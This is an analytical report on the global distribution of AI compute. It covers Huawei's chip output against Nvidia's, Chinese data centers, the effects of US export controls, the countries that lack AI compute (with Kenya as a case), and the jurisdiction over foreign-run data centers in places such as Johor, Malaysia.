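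Memory is the tighter limit on China's AI chip production for now. AI chips generally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is only beginning to make HBM in volume.

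Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by adding up what each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100e. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips amount to 23 million, so Huawei's share is:

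0.88 ÷ 23 = 3.8%

Huawei makes no more than 6% as much compute as Nvidia, even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic production, so all Chinese designers together would make a little under 5% as much as Nvidia.

With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make around 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. The reason for the gap changes over that period. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of it. By 2028, Epoch AI expects those ratios to be 11 and 9:

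2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Chinese memory production therefore grows quickly in this forecast, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that Huawei gains little from it.

The 1% figure leaves out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR. With those included, Huawei chips that probably use Chinese memory already amount to about 500,000 H100e in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's published plans do not include more chips of this kind, but a severe HBM shortage could change those plans.

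Earlier forecasts of Huawei's production were often too low. In July 2025 Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 Ascend chips that year, but Epoch AI now estimates that it made 800,000. That matches McGuire's aggressive scenario from December 2025 and is twice his median estimate. However, much of this production used foreign dies and memory, and replacing them will be harder than stockpiling them.

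### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 GPUs so that any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. On paper, it has more computing power than Nvidia's system with 72 B200 chips:

CloudMatrix 384: 384 × 0.76 ≈ 290 H100e

72 B200s: 72 × 2.3 ≈ 170 H100e

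Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect up to 8,192 chips. At that size Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. Data between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested, so performance depends on how well software keeps heavy traffic between neighboring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how serious this congestion is.

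Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei's Ascend chips are more competitive at inference than at training. Inference often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip can do the inference work of about three Ascend 950DTs, but the training work of eight to ten. This helps explain why Chinese companies often use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

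Linking chips does not increase their supply. If Huawei put all 320,000 of its 950DTs for 2026 into full-size SuperPoDs, they would fill 39 SuperPoDs, which together would have less computing power than Colossus 2.

### The Horinger data center

Huawei's own data center in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is a large site with Chinese chips, but it has far less computing power than the largest American site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2, the American site with the most computing power, is the comparison here: Horinger has 7% of its computing power and 18% of its IT power, so it gets about 40% as much computing power from each megawatt.

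| Date | Latest building in operation | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | Building 2 | 216 | 104,000 |
| Early 2028 (projected) | Building 6 | 351 | 141,000 |

Epoch AI starts with the cooling equipment because satellite images cannot show the chips. The number and size of the cooling units indicate how much heat a building can remove, which is close to the power its equipment can use. The images can also show signs that a building has started operating. Many satellites photograph each color a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves colored smears in the image. Epoch AI saw these smears on Building 4 in May 2026, along with cars parked in front. Two months earlier, a crane stood over the building and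 no vapor was visible above its cooling towers.

To get from power to computing capacity, Epoch AI uses company disclosures and what it knows about which chips were available at the time. It also assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the Horinger area. For Building 6, which can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators, Epoch AI assumes Ascend 950DTs:

100,000 × 0.505 × 0.76 ≈ 38,000 H100e

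This is close to the 37,000 that the building adds in the table.

The chip types and the occupancy rate are the least certain parts of the estimate, because neither is visible from above. Even if every rack were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e, less than a tenth of Colossus 2. The published cost of $6.4 billion probably does not reflect what Huawei paid, because it matches Epoch AI's general figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

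### DeepSeek's planned site

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for inference at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. An earlier report, covered in ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026), described a 1-gigawatt campus in Ulanqab, a city in the same region.

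The chips would provide about as much compute as Horinger has now:

160,000 × 0.505 ≈ 81,000 H100e

The ordered chips would need a little under 0.3 gigawatts at the power per chip that Epoch AI projects for Horinger's Building 6. That fits TechNode's statement that they would fill only part of the site. The order equals half of Epoch AI's estimate for 950DT production in 2026. The project is plausible, but its schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make and how many other customers are waiting for them.

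The chips in the plan are not yet installed, so Hart (2026) goes too far in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* by treating the plan as confirmation that China's build-out has moved from planning to execution.

Ulanqab attracts data centers with cheap land and electricity and a cool climate. The energy company Envision opened a campus there in August 2026, with a planned total capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Envision calls the campus the world's largest single AI computing facility. The 2 gigawatts is announced capacity, so it isn't comparable to Horinger's installed 170 megawatts.

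### Official totals and the 2030 target

The Chinese government wants the country to have 9,800 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity by 2030, as Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026) reports. The industry ministry's plan, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), gives 1,590 EFLOPS for 2025. Capacity would have to grow about 44% a year to reach the target:

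(9,800 ÷ 1,590)^(1/5) ≈ 1.44

That is much slower than China's recent growth. The official total reached 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to Xinhua (2026).

Official totals and H100e figures are not directly comparable, partly because the June total counts 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones. A rough conversion uses the H100's 16-bit speed of about 989 trillion operations per second:

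2,185 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 million H100e

The conversion could be off by a factor of two if officials used the higher speeds that chipmakers advertise for calculations in which a chip can skip zeros. The Top500 ranking of supercomputers measures EFLOPS differently, using a more demanding type of calculation, as South China Morning Post's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) explains.

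It is also unclear exactly which chips the official total covers. ChinaTalk estimates the compute available to China at 2.7 million H100e based on chip supply, or 2.8 million based on demand, but the supply figure includes foreign compute that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's customs estimate points to a higher number. If China had 10% of the world's roughly 44 million H100e in July 2026, it had 4.4 million, twice the converted official total.

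The official figure for 2025 converts to about 1.6 million H100e, which is much closer to Epoch AI's estimate with smuggled chips (1.7 million) than to its estimate without them. This also weakens the support that IDC's lower forecast gave to the second estimate. The match could be a coincidence, so it does not prove that officials counted smuggled chips.

If the 2030 target is also for 16-bit numbers, it amounts to about 9.9 million H100e, or nine times the compute of Colossus 2. To reach it, China would need to add about 1.7 million H100e a year from mid-2026, compared with the roughly 1.1 million its chip designers will make in 2026. It could meet the target with imports or with faster domestic production later in the decade. Even then, it would have less than a quarter of the compute the world had in July 2026.

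Capacity figures also don't show how much of the capacity is used. People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) puts the national utilization rate of computing facilities at 71.4%. But in late 2025, the state research institute CAICT found that use of AI computing centers varied widely, with particular room for improvement at those built by local governments or state-owned investors. Some of these centers are too small to train a large model, and developers cannot easily combine chips from different Chinese designers in one training run.

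### How Chinese developers manage with less

**Efficient designs.** The best-documented method is the mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few for each token, or piece of text. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says that it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of only 48 billion per token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and Meituan used about 35 trillion tokens:

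6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

Using every parameter for every token would have taken 33 times as much compute.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find Meituan's account technically plausible. Meituan said that its chips had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which suggests Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar. A 910B can do about 376 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at 30% of that speed and made progress 60% of the time, training on 50,000 of them would take:

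10^25 ÷ (50,000 × 376 × 10^12 × 0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 3 million seconds, or 34 days

LongCat shows that Chinese chips can train a large model, but it performs below the leading models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is better evidence that efficient designs can get close to the frontier. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that training it took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, assuming it used as much training data as LongCat. That is about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, yet Kimi K3 came second on one private set of office tasks in July 2026. Moonshot still appears to use Nvidia chips for its most important training runs, so Kimi K3's success is not evidence for Huawei's hardware.

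Efficient designs save less compute than these figures suggest, because the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute a developer uses on a model. The rest goes to experiments and other development work, where a shortage of chips limits how many ideas a company can test.

Open release lets Chinese developers build on one another's work without repeating all the experiments behind it. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has an architecture close to that of DeepSeek-V3, whose design and weights DeepSeek had already published. It is hard to tell how many months of progress this saves. American developers can read the same papers, so openness helps Chinese companies most where it saves work that their American competitors have the resources to do themselves.

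Training a model on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, can be much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. In 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model, which greatly improved their mathematical reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. These accusations come from competitors, and outsiders cannot measure how much any Chinese model gained. If the American crackdown on distillation is effective and Chinese models fall further behind over the following year, that would suggest distillation had been important, although a worsening chip shortage could produce the same result.

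### Do export controls work?

Supporters of the controls argue that they keep China short of compute. McGuire points out that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and will be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. He also notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint.

Critics argue that the controls speed up China's own industry by giving Huawei customers that would otherwise have chosen Nvidia. Those customers find faults in Huawei's chips and software, which helps it improve both. Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from about 90% before the controls to about 50% by May 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies are also committing money to domestic suppliers, and ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that the controls increasingly affect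 how Chinese companies design models and clusters, and have less effect on whether they can build them.

Huawei will make nearly twice as many Ascend chips in 2026 as in 2025, while Nvidia's chip count will rise by less than a third. But the total computing power of Huawei's output will grow by only about half, because so many of the new chips are 950s. Nvidia's will grow about 2.5-fold, from roughly 9 million to 23 million H100e, so Huawei will fall further behind in computing power.

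Huawei is currently limited mostly by supply rather than demand, which also weakens the critics' argument. If Huawei can already sell nearly every chip it makes, more customers cannot raise its output much until it gets more memory. Nvidia chips would then mostly add to China's compute rather than replace Huawei's. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong had as much computing power as about eight months of Huawei's 2026 production.

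Controls on chipmaking machines and memory directly reduce that supply, so they slow the domestic industry in the short term, even if they encourage investment in Chinese alternatives. That investment would probably continue without the controls. The Chinese government identified AI hardware as a weakness in 2017, years before the chip controls, and it kept restricting Nvidia imports after the US government had allowed them.

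There is strong evidence that the controls keep China short of compute, but weaker evidence that they keep Chinese models far behind. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet its best models trail the leading ones by only three to five months. So far the shortage has been more visible in high server prices and Moonshot's suspension of new subscriptions than in the quality of the best Chinese models.

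The critics could still be right after 2030. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be up to 20 times its 2026 output but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, which would fit more transistors into the same area without the most advanced lithography machines. Export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding the layers. Huawei's first AI chip with stacked logic is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

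## Countries with little or no AI compute

At the end of 2024, nine leading cloud companies offered AI chips for rent in only 33 countries. More than 150 countries had none, and South Africa was the only African country that had any. These figures come from Oxford researchers who counted cloud regions, a method that is good for finding countries that host nothing but does not rank the others well. Poorer countries also buy very little cloud computing from abroad, so renting has not made up for the lack of computing at home.

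### The census of October 2023

Lehdonvirta and colleagues used the six hyperscalers' websites and customer pages to record the country of every cloud region they offered in October 2023. They also checked whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia chips in each region. They found neither the H800 nor the A800, which were versions for the Chinese market, in any region, so the results depend on the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100, the newest.

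The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of these regions, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips. The team treated the A100 and H100 as suitable for training and the V100 as suitable mainly for inference. It sorted countries by the best chip available in each, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China.

| Category | Best chip on offer | Countries |
|---|---|---|
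| Compute North (17) | A100 or H100 | Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| Compute South (13) | V100 | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
| Compute Desert, with cloud regions (9) | None | Bahrain, Belgium, Finland, Norway, Philippines, Poland, Qatar, Spain, United Arab Emirates |
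| Compute Desert, without cloud regions | None | All other countries |

China had 27 regions with GPUs, the United States had 22, and all other countries together had 52. The newest chips, H100s, were much more concentrated. Eight of the nine regions that had them were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. None of China's regions had H100s, but nine had A100s.

The Desert includes many rich countries. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* reports that 13 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had chips for training, four had chips only for inference, and the other 21 had neither. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that rich countries in the Desert can compensate by building state-owned compute or using their diplomatic influence, while poor ones have few such options.

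They also place all lower-middle-income and low-income countries in the Desert, which is wrong for India. India is in Compute North, and *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital development, classes it as lower-middle-income. India is the most populous country in that income group.

### The recount

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by the same team, repeated the count and added three European cloud companies: Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. It found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suitable for training and nine had chips suitable only for inference. The United States had 26 regions with AI chips, China had 22 and the European Union had 27.

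The recount also covered the nationality of the cloud companies. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to a 2025 New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald. Sixty-three of the American companies' regions were outside the United States, and 19 of the Chinese companies' were outside China. Since the United States and China together hosted 48 regions, other countries hosted:

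132 − 48 = 84

American companies ran about three-quarters of these 84, even if a few of their 63 foreign regions were in China.

Nvidia supplied most of the chips, including those in 16 of the 19 regions that Chinese companies ran abroad. So a country that chose Alibaba to avoid depending on an American cloud company would usually still have depended on an American chip designer.

Researchers have defined the highest level of sovereignty over cloud compute as having domestic companies run the data centers on a country's territory. Only the United States, China and a few European countries qualified, although the count leaves out smaller local companies that could matter in their home markets. The European countries would not qualify if the chips also had to be domestic, because Europe has no AI chips of its own.

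The two counts differ in what they cover, so they don't show that seven more countries gained training chips in about 14 months. The first census recorded only Nvidia GPUs, while the recount includes chips from other designers, so a country could enter the list without anyone installing new chips there. The recount also covers three more companies, but they make little difference, since European companies ran only six of the regions with AI chips.

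Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a cloud region with V100s in 2023, but Brazil was the only South American country in the recount. The cloud companies may have withdrawn those chips, or the recount may have left them out. A proper comparison would cover the same companies and chip types on both dates.

The OECD now collects similar data automatically, but its figures don't continue the series either, because it counts availability zones (the smaller units that make up a cloud region) and covers Baidu but not yet Huawei.

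### Testing the categories

Region counts are a poor guide to how much compute a country has. In the recount, countries other than the United States and China had 64% of the regions with AI chips, but only about 18% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's customs estimate. American regions are probably larger, and the count leaves out private clusters such as Colossus 2. Interviewees told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that some regions have only enough GPUs for a limited number of customers, but none would give figures.

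South Africa shows how misleading the ranking can be. According to iAfrica, it was among the top 13 countries because it had four regions with AI chips, as many as South Korea and Australia. Two regions had chips for training and two had chips for inference. American companies ran three of the regions and a Chinese company ran the fourth.

However, Nvidia estimated, according to Computer Weekly, that Africa had only about 80 of its GPUs before Cassava Technologies, an African company, began installing more. If that estimate covered every Nvidia GPU on the continent, the four South African cloud regions would have averaged at most 20 each, less than a third of one standard rack. The estimate probably leaves out the hyperscalers' chips. Still, a count of regions doesn't measure how many chips each one has.

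The division between Compute North and Compute South is also not absolute. The OECD rates the V100 as suitable for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose. A developer in a Compute South country could therefore use one to adapt a small open-weight model to a local language, which may be more useful there than training a new model from scratch.

The census misplaces Finland. It puts Finland in the Desert because the country's only cloud region had none of the listed GPUs. But LUMI, a supercomputer in the Finnish town of Kajaani, has 11,912 AMD GPUs. The census missed it because it belongs to a group of European governments, and its chips were not on the list anyway. Lehdonvirta and colleagues consider LUMI a possible serious alternative to cloud companies for AI development. The categories are meant to show which countries have legal power over AI compute,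 and Finland has that power over LUMI.

Leaving out Google's TPUs could have caused similar errors in 2023 wherever Google offered TPUs but none of the six companies offered the listed GPUs. The Desert label is more reliable for poor countries, since few of them can afford a supercomputer like LUMI.

### The gap by income

The World Bank groups countries by income and compares them using 2025 data on supercomputers and co-location data centers, whose owners rent space to customers who bring their own servers.

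| Share of world total | High-income countries | China | Other middle- and low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 17% | 17% | 65% |
| Economic output | 64% | 17% | 19% |
| Co-location data center capacity | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Capacity of the top 500 supercomputers | 97% | 2% | 1% |

Middle- and low-income countries other than China produce 19% of the world's economic output and have 16% of its co-location data center capacity, so their shortage of ordinary data center space is mostly explained by low income. They have only 1% of supercomputing capacity, far less than would be expected from income alone.

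Low-income countries have 9% of the world's people and 0.3% of its economic output, but less than 0.1% of its co-location data center capacity and none of the top 500 supercomputers. Sub-Saharan Africa, with 16% of the world's people, also has none of these supercomputers. According to one survey, a single AI institute at Harvard University has more computing power than all African-owned facilities combined.

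Neither measure directly counts AI compute. The supercomputer list leaves out many commercial AI clusters, and the World Bank thinks the list understates China's capacity. Co-location data leave out data centers that hyperscalers build for themselves.

Poorer countries could in principle make up for the lack of local compute by buying it abroad, but they buy little. American companies account for about 87% of the world's cloud exports. High-income countries bought 84% of American cloud exports in 2023, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2% and low-income countries almost nothing. These shares are rough because trade statistics miss most of the hyperscalers' foreign sales, but the gap between richer and poorer countries is too large for the missing sales to explain fully.

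### Whether poorer countries should build or rent

The World Bank argues that compute is easy to trade, so a government should compare the cost of a domestic data center with the cost of renting from abroad. A data center needs reliable and affordable electricity, fast internet connections, skilled staff and enough local customers. Without these, a country could end up with an expensive data center that few people use. Subsidies for data centers can also raise electricity prices and take money away from industries that employ more people.

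For countries without basic digital infrastructure, the World Bank recommends investing in broadband first. It notes that Africa has a growing number of undersea cables but too few lines to carry data inland.

Renting is expensive. The World Bank lists the price of an Amazon machine with H100s as $98 an hour, or about $860,000 for a year of continuous use. Free cloud credits often go unused in developing countries because too few people know how to set up and run large computing jobs. Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, told the New York Times that his best students regularly leave for countries where they can access GPUs.

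The main legal argument for building data centers is that hosting them gives a state power. Lehdonvirta and colleagues think this power depends on the type of chip. A country with training chips could set conditions on training, such as an audit, while a country with only inference chips could decide which AI systems may run on them. Countries in the Desert would have to try to enforce their rules on computers abroad, where other governments may object.

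The ease of trade that makes renting possible also weakens this legal power. If a small country demanded an audit, most developers could train their models somewhere else. A country could still control which systems run in its own data centers, but its residents could use foreign ones over the internet. Hosting therefore gives the most leverage to countries that developers cannot easily replace, above all the United States. A large market, like the European Union's, also gives leverage, but most poor countries don't have one either.

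Security of supply is a better reason to build data centers. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2025) points out that the American and Chinese governments have both shown they can use their countries' central position in digital networks as a weapon. However, a local data center run by an American or Chinese company only partly protects a country from this, because the company must also obey its home government.

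Some arrangements fall between building and renting. Small countries can share a regional data center or set up a data embassy, which is a data center abroad with the legal protections of an embassy. Estonia has had one in Luxembourg since 2017 and backs up important government data there on its own hardware. A data embassy protects a country's own data but gives it no control over anyone else's AI models. Brookings recommends technical standards and contracts that make it easier to move work between suppliers, which would make renting less risky.

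For most low-income countries, renting computing power first seems to make more sense than building data centers. Electricity, broadband and training are useful even if AI demand turns out to be low, while AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. Building makes more sense where data cannot leave the country, or where universities and companies already have enough work to keep the chips in use.

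### Kenya and the Olkaria data center

Kenya is in the Desert in both counts, although it has several data centers. In September 2026, the American company Digital Realty opened another, NBO2, in Nairobi for cloud companies, banks and internet providers, according to allAfrica's *New NBO2 Data Centre Strengthens Kenya's Bid* (2026). NBO2 should support AI services, but that doesn't show that it has many AI chips. Cassava plans to deploy 12,000 Nvidia GPUs across Kenya and four other African countries. The company expects its program to meet only 10% to 20% of the region's demand for AI computing.

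Kenyan developers rent computing power abroad. Qhala, a start-up building a language model for African languages, uses data centers outside Africa. In 2025, its employees did much of their work in the morning, when most American programmers were asleep and data moved faster. Distance was a problem for Qhala because it had to move large amounts of data as well as wait for remote servers to respond.

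In May 2024, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion data center at Olkaria, a geothermal field in Kenya's Rift Valley. It would have hosted Microsoft's first cloud region in East Africa. It was to start at about 100 megawatts and eventually reach 1 gigawatt, according to Quartz (2026). Tech Labari's *Kenya’s $1 Billion Data Center Project Stalls* gives May 2026 as the target for opening. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* reports that the developers had not broken ground by September 2025.

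President William Ruto blamed the delay on electricity. He said that the site needed 1,000 megawatts, while the whole country had about 3,000, and that running it would mean cutting off half the country. But 1,000 megawatts was the long-term target. As shares of national capacity, the full project and its first phase would be:

Full project: 1,000 ÷ 3,000 = 33%

First phase: 100 ÷ 3,000 = 3.3%

Kenya could more plausibly have powered the first phase, though new geothermal plants take years to build. Ruto's objection therefore explains why the project could not reach full size soon, but not why it failed to start.

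Money better explains why the project stalled. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that it stalled because the Kenyan government did not meet Microsoft's demand for guaranteed annual payments for capacity. The demand suggests that Microsoft doubted private customers would use all the capacity. The guarantee would in effect have made the government a long-term tenant of a data center in its own country, and it could have had to pay for computing that nobody used.

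Kenya's government says it has not abandoned the $1 billion Microsoft data centre project, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*. In September 2026, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still called it Microsoft's most stalled African project.

If Microsoft filled the first phase entirely with AI chips, and it had as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 2, it would have:

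100 × 1,180 ≈ 118,000 H100e

The real figure would probably be much lower, because a general cloud region also needs many ordinary servers. Even a tenth of the full figure would be a large addition for East Africa. Qhala could rent chips much closer to home, and the Kenyan government could inspect the site and enforce its laws there. But foreign companies would still own and run the site, and the chips would probably be American.

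It is also unclear how much tax revenue Kenya would receive. Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026) questions whether the companies would pay normal land charges on a site they received for free, and points to a tax treaty between Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

Smaller projects may be easier to power and fill. A 60-megawatt site with the local developer EcoCloud, still under discussion in May 2026, would need about 2% of Kenya's generating capacity. Experts quoted in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) also favor smaller sites. The Greek company Amaco Energy Group has proposed a $1.5 billion AI data center in Mombasa that would not use the national grid, according to Whitehead's *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*.

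CircleID reports that Oracle is also setting up a cloud region inside an existing Nairobi data center. If that region offers AI chips, Kenyan developers could rent them locally without waiting for Olkaria. Neither Oxford count would have included it, because Oracle is not one of the nine companies.

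## Data centers run by foreign companies, and the case of Malaysia

American companies run about half of the data center capacity outside the United States, if investment is a fair guide to capacity. A host government can inspect these sites, but their operators must also obey the laws of their home country. One campus in the Malaysian state of Johor has about seven times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site. A Singaporean company runs the campus, which uses American chips whose owner is unknown.

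### Two governments with a claim on one building

Under international law, a state has authority over what happens on its territory, and it can also claim authority over its citizens and companies when they act abroad. A data center in Malaysia run by an American company is therefore subject to both Malaysian and American law.

A government can have a legal claim without having control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) records separately where AI suppliers have their headquarters and where they produce, and warns that neither link proves government control. A country's totals on the two measures can differ greatly. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four.

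The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud companies under American jurisdiction to hand over customer data they control, wherever they store it, in response to a valid legal demand such as a warrant. If a Malaysian bank kept its records in a Microsoft data center in Malaysia, an American court could order Microsoft to produce them. Microsoft could challenge the order, but the records' location alone would not defeat it.

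China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organizations to assist state intelligence work. This duty is broader because it does not depend on a criminal case or a warrant.

The CLOUD Act covers only access to data. American officials would need other powers, such as export controls, to close a foreign data center or decide which models may be trained there.

### The study of 775 projects

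To estimate how much foreign compute these laws could reach, Richardson, Yi and colleagues searched for data center projects in every country except the United States (*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, 2026). They asked an AI search tool a standard question about each country and checked the results by hand. By the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, together worth $360 billion.

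The team counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided its cloud services, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. To identify operators, the team started with a list of well-known cloud companies and checked what each one did in each project.

Most projects do not disclose how many chips they have, so the team used reported investment as a stand-in for compute. This gives large sites more weight than small ones, but it assumes a dollar buys the same amount of compute everywhere.

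| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | almost 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The study gives no margin of error for the 48%. The projects with no known operator set a range, however. The American share would still be 48% if none of them had an American operator, and 84% if all of them did. If they followed the same pattern as the other projects, it would be:

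48 ÷ (100 − 36) = 75%

Other errors could make the figure too high or too low. Some planned projects will never open, and many projects have no published investment figure. The data also cover China poorly, which probably inflates the American share.

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. They conclude that American law could reach about 76% of global capacity. The 54% is not specific to AI. A version for AI can use Epoch AI's customs estimate, which puts 72% of AI compute in the United States and 18% outside both the United States and China. If American companies run 56% of that 18%, and none of the compute in China, the total is:

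0.72 + (0.18 × 0.56) ≈ 82%

The Oxford recount of cloud regions found a higher American share in these other countries, about three-quarters, which would raise the total to about 85%.

### What Johor has and what companies have announced

Johor lies just across the border from Singapore, which paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because they were straining its land, water and electricity. Much of the investment moved to Johor. Johor had almost no data center capacity in 2020 but about 80% of Malaysia's total by 2024, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, a research office that monitors East Asian economies. AMRO also attributes the growth to cheap electricity, nearby undersea cables and Malaysia's neutrality between the United States and China.

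Property consultancies roughly agree on how much data center capacity is running in Johor but disagree on how much will be added. The figures below come from Yaacob's *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (2026), AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026).

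| Consultancy | Running (megawatts) | Under construction or planned (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Cushman & Wakefield, first half of 2026 | 1,110 | 3,088 |
| JLL, July 2026 | about 875 | about 6,100 |
| Knight Frank, August 2026 | not reported | 8,542 |

The highest estimate of future capacity is nearly three times the lowest, probably because the consultancies differ on how firm a plan must be before they count it. Cushman & Wakefield found only 602 megawatts under construction.

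These totals include ordinary data centers. The best evidence on AI compute is for one campus near Johor Bahru, the state capital. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that the campus had 584,000 H100e and 473 megawatts of IT power in October 2026, about half the computing power of Colossus 2. In satellite images from January, buildings with 240 megawatts, or 282,000 H100e, looked complete. Epoch AI infers from construction progress as of April that the rest is running.

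### Who owns and uses the chips

DayOne, which runs the Nusajaya campus, is based in Singapore and began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data center company. Epoch AI believes the campus uses Nvidia's H100 and B300 chips but doesn't know who owns the chips. Elsewhere in Johor, large investors include Amazon and Microsoft from the United States and Alibaba and Tencent from China. NTT of Japan also has a data center there.

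Less is known about who uses the data centers, though the industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's capacity serves the Chinese market. If Chinese companies rent much of the AI compute, the American export rule of November 2026 could prevent operators in Johor from getting new chips to serve those companies, even at sites that no American company runs.

### What Malaysia earns

Malaysia keeps only about 30% of the value added from building a data center, according to AMRO, mostly through construction work and materials such as cement and steel. The share is probably lower for an AI data center. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of IT power, which leaves:

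(38 − 26) ÷ 38 ≈ 32%

To keep 30%, Malaysia would have to supply almost everything except the servers and networks, but it also imports much of the power and cooling equipment.

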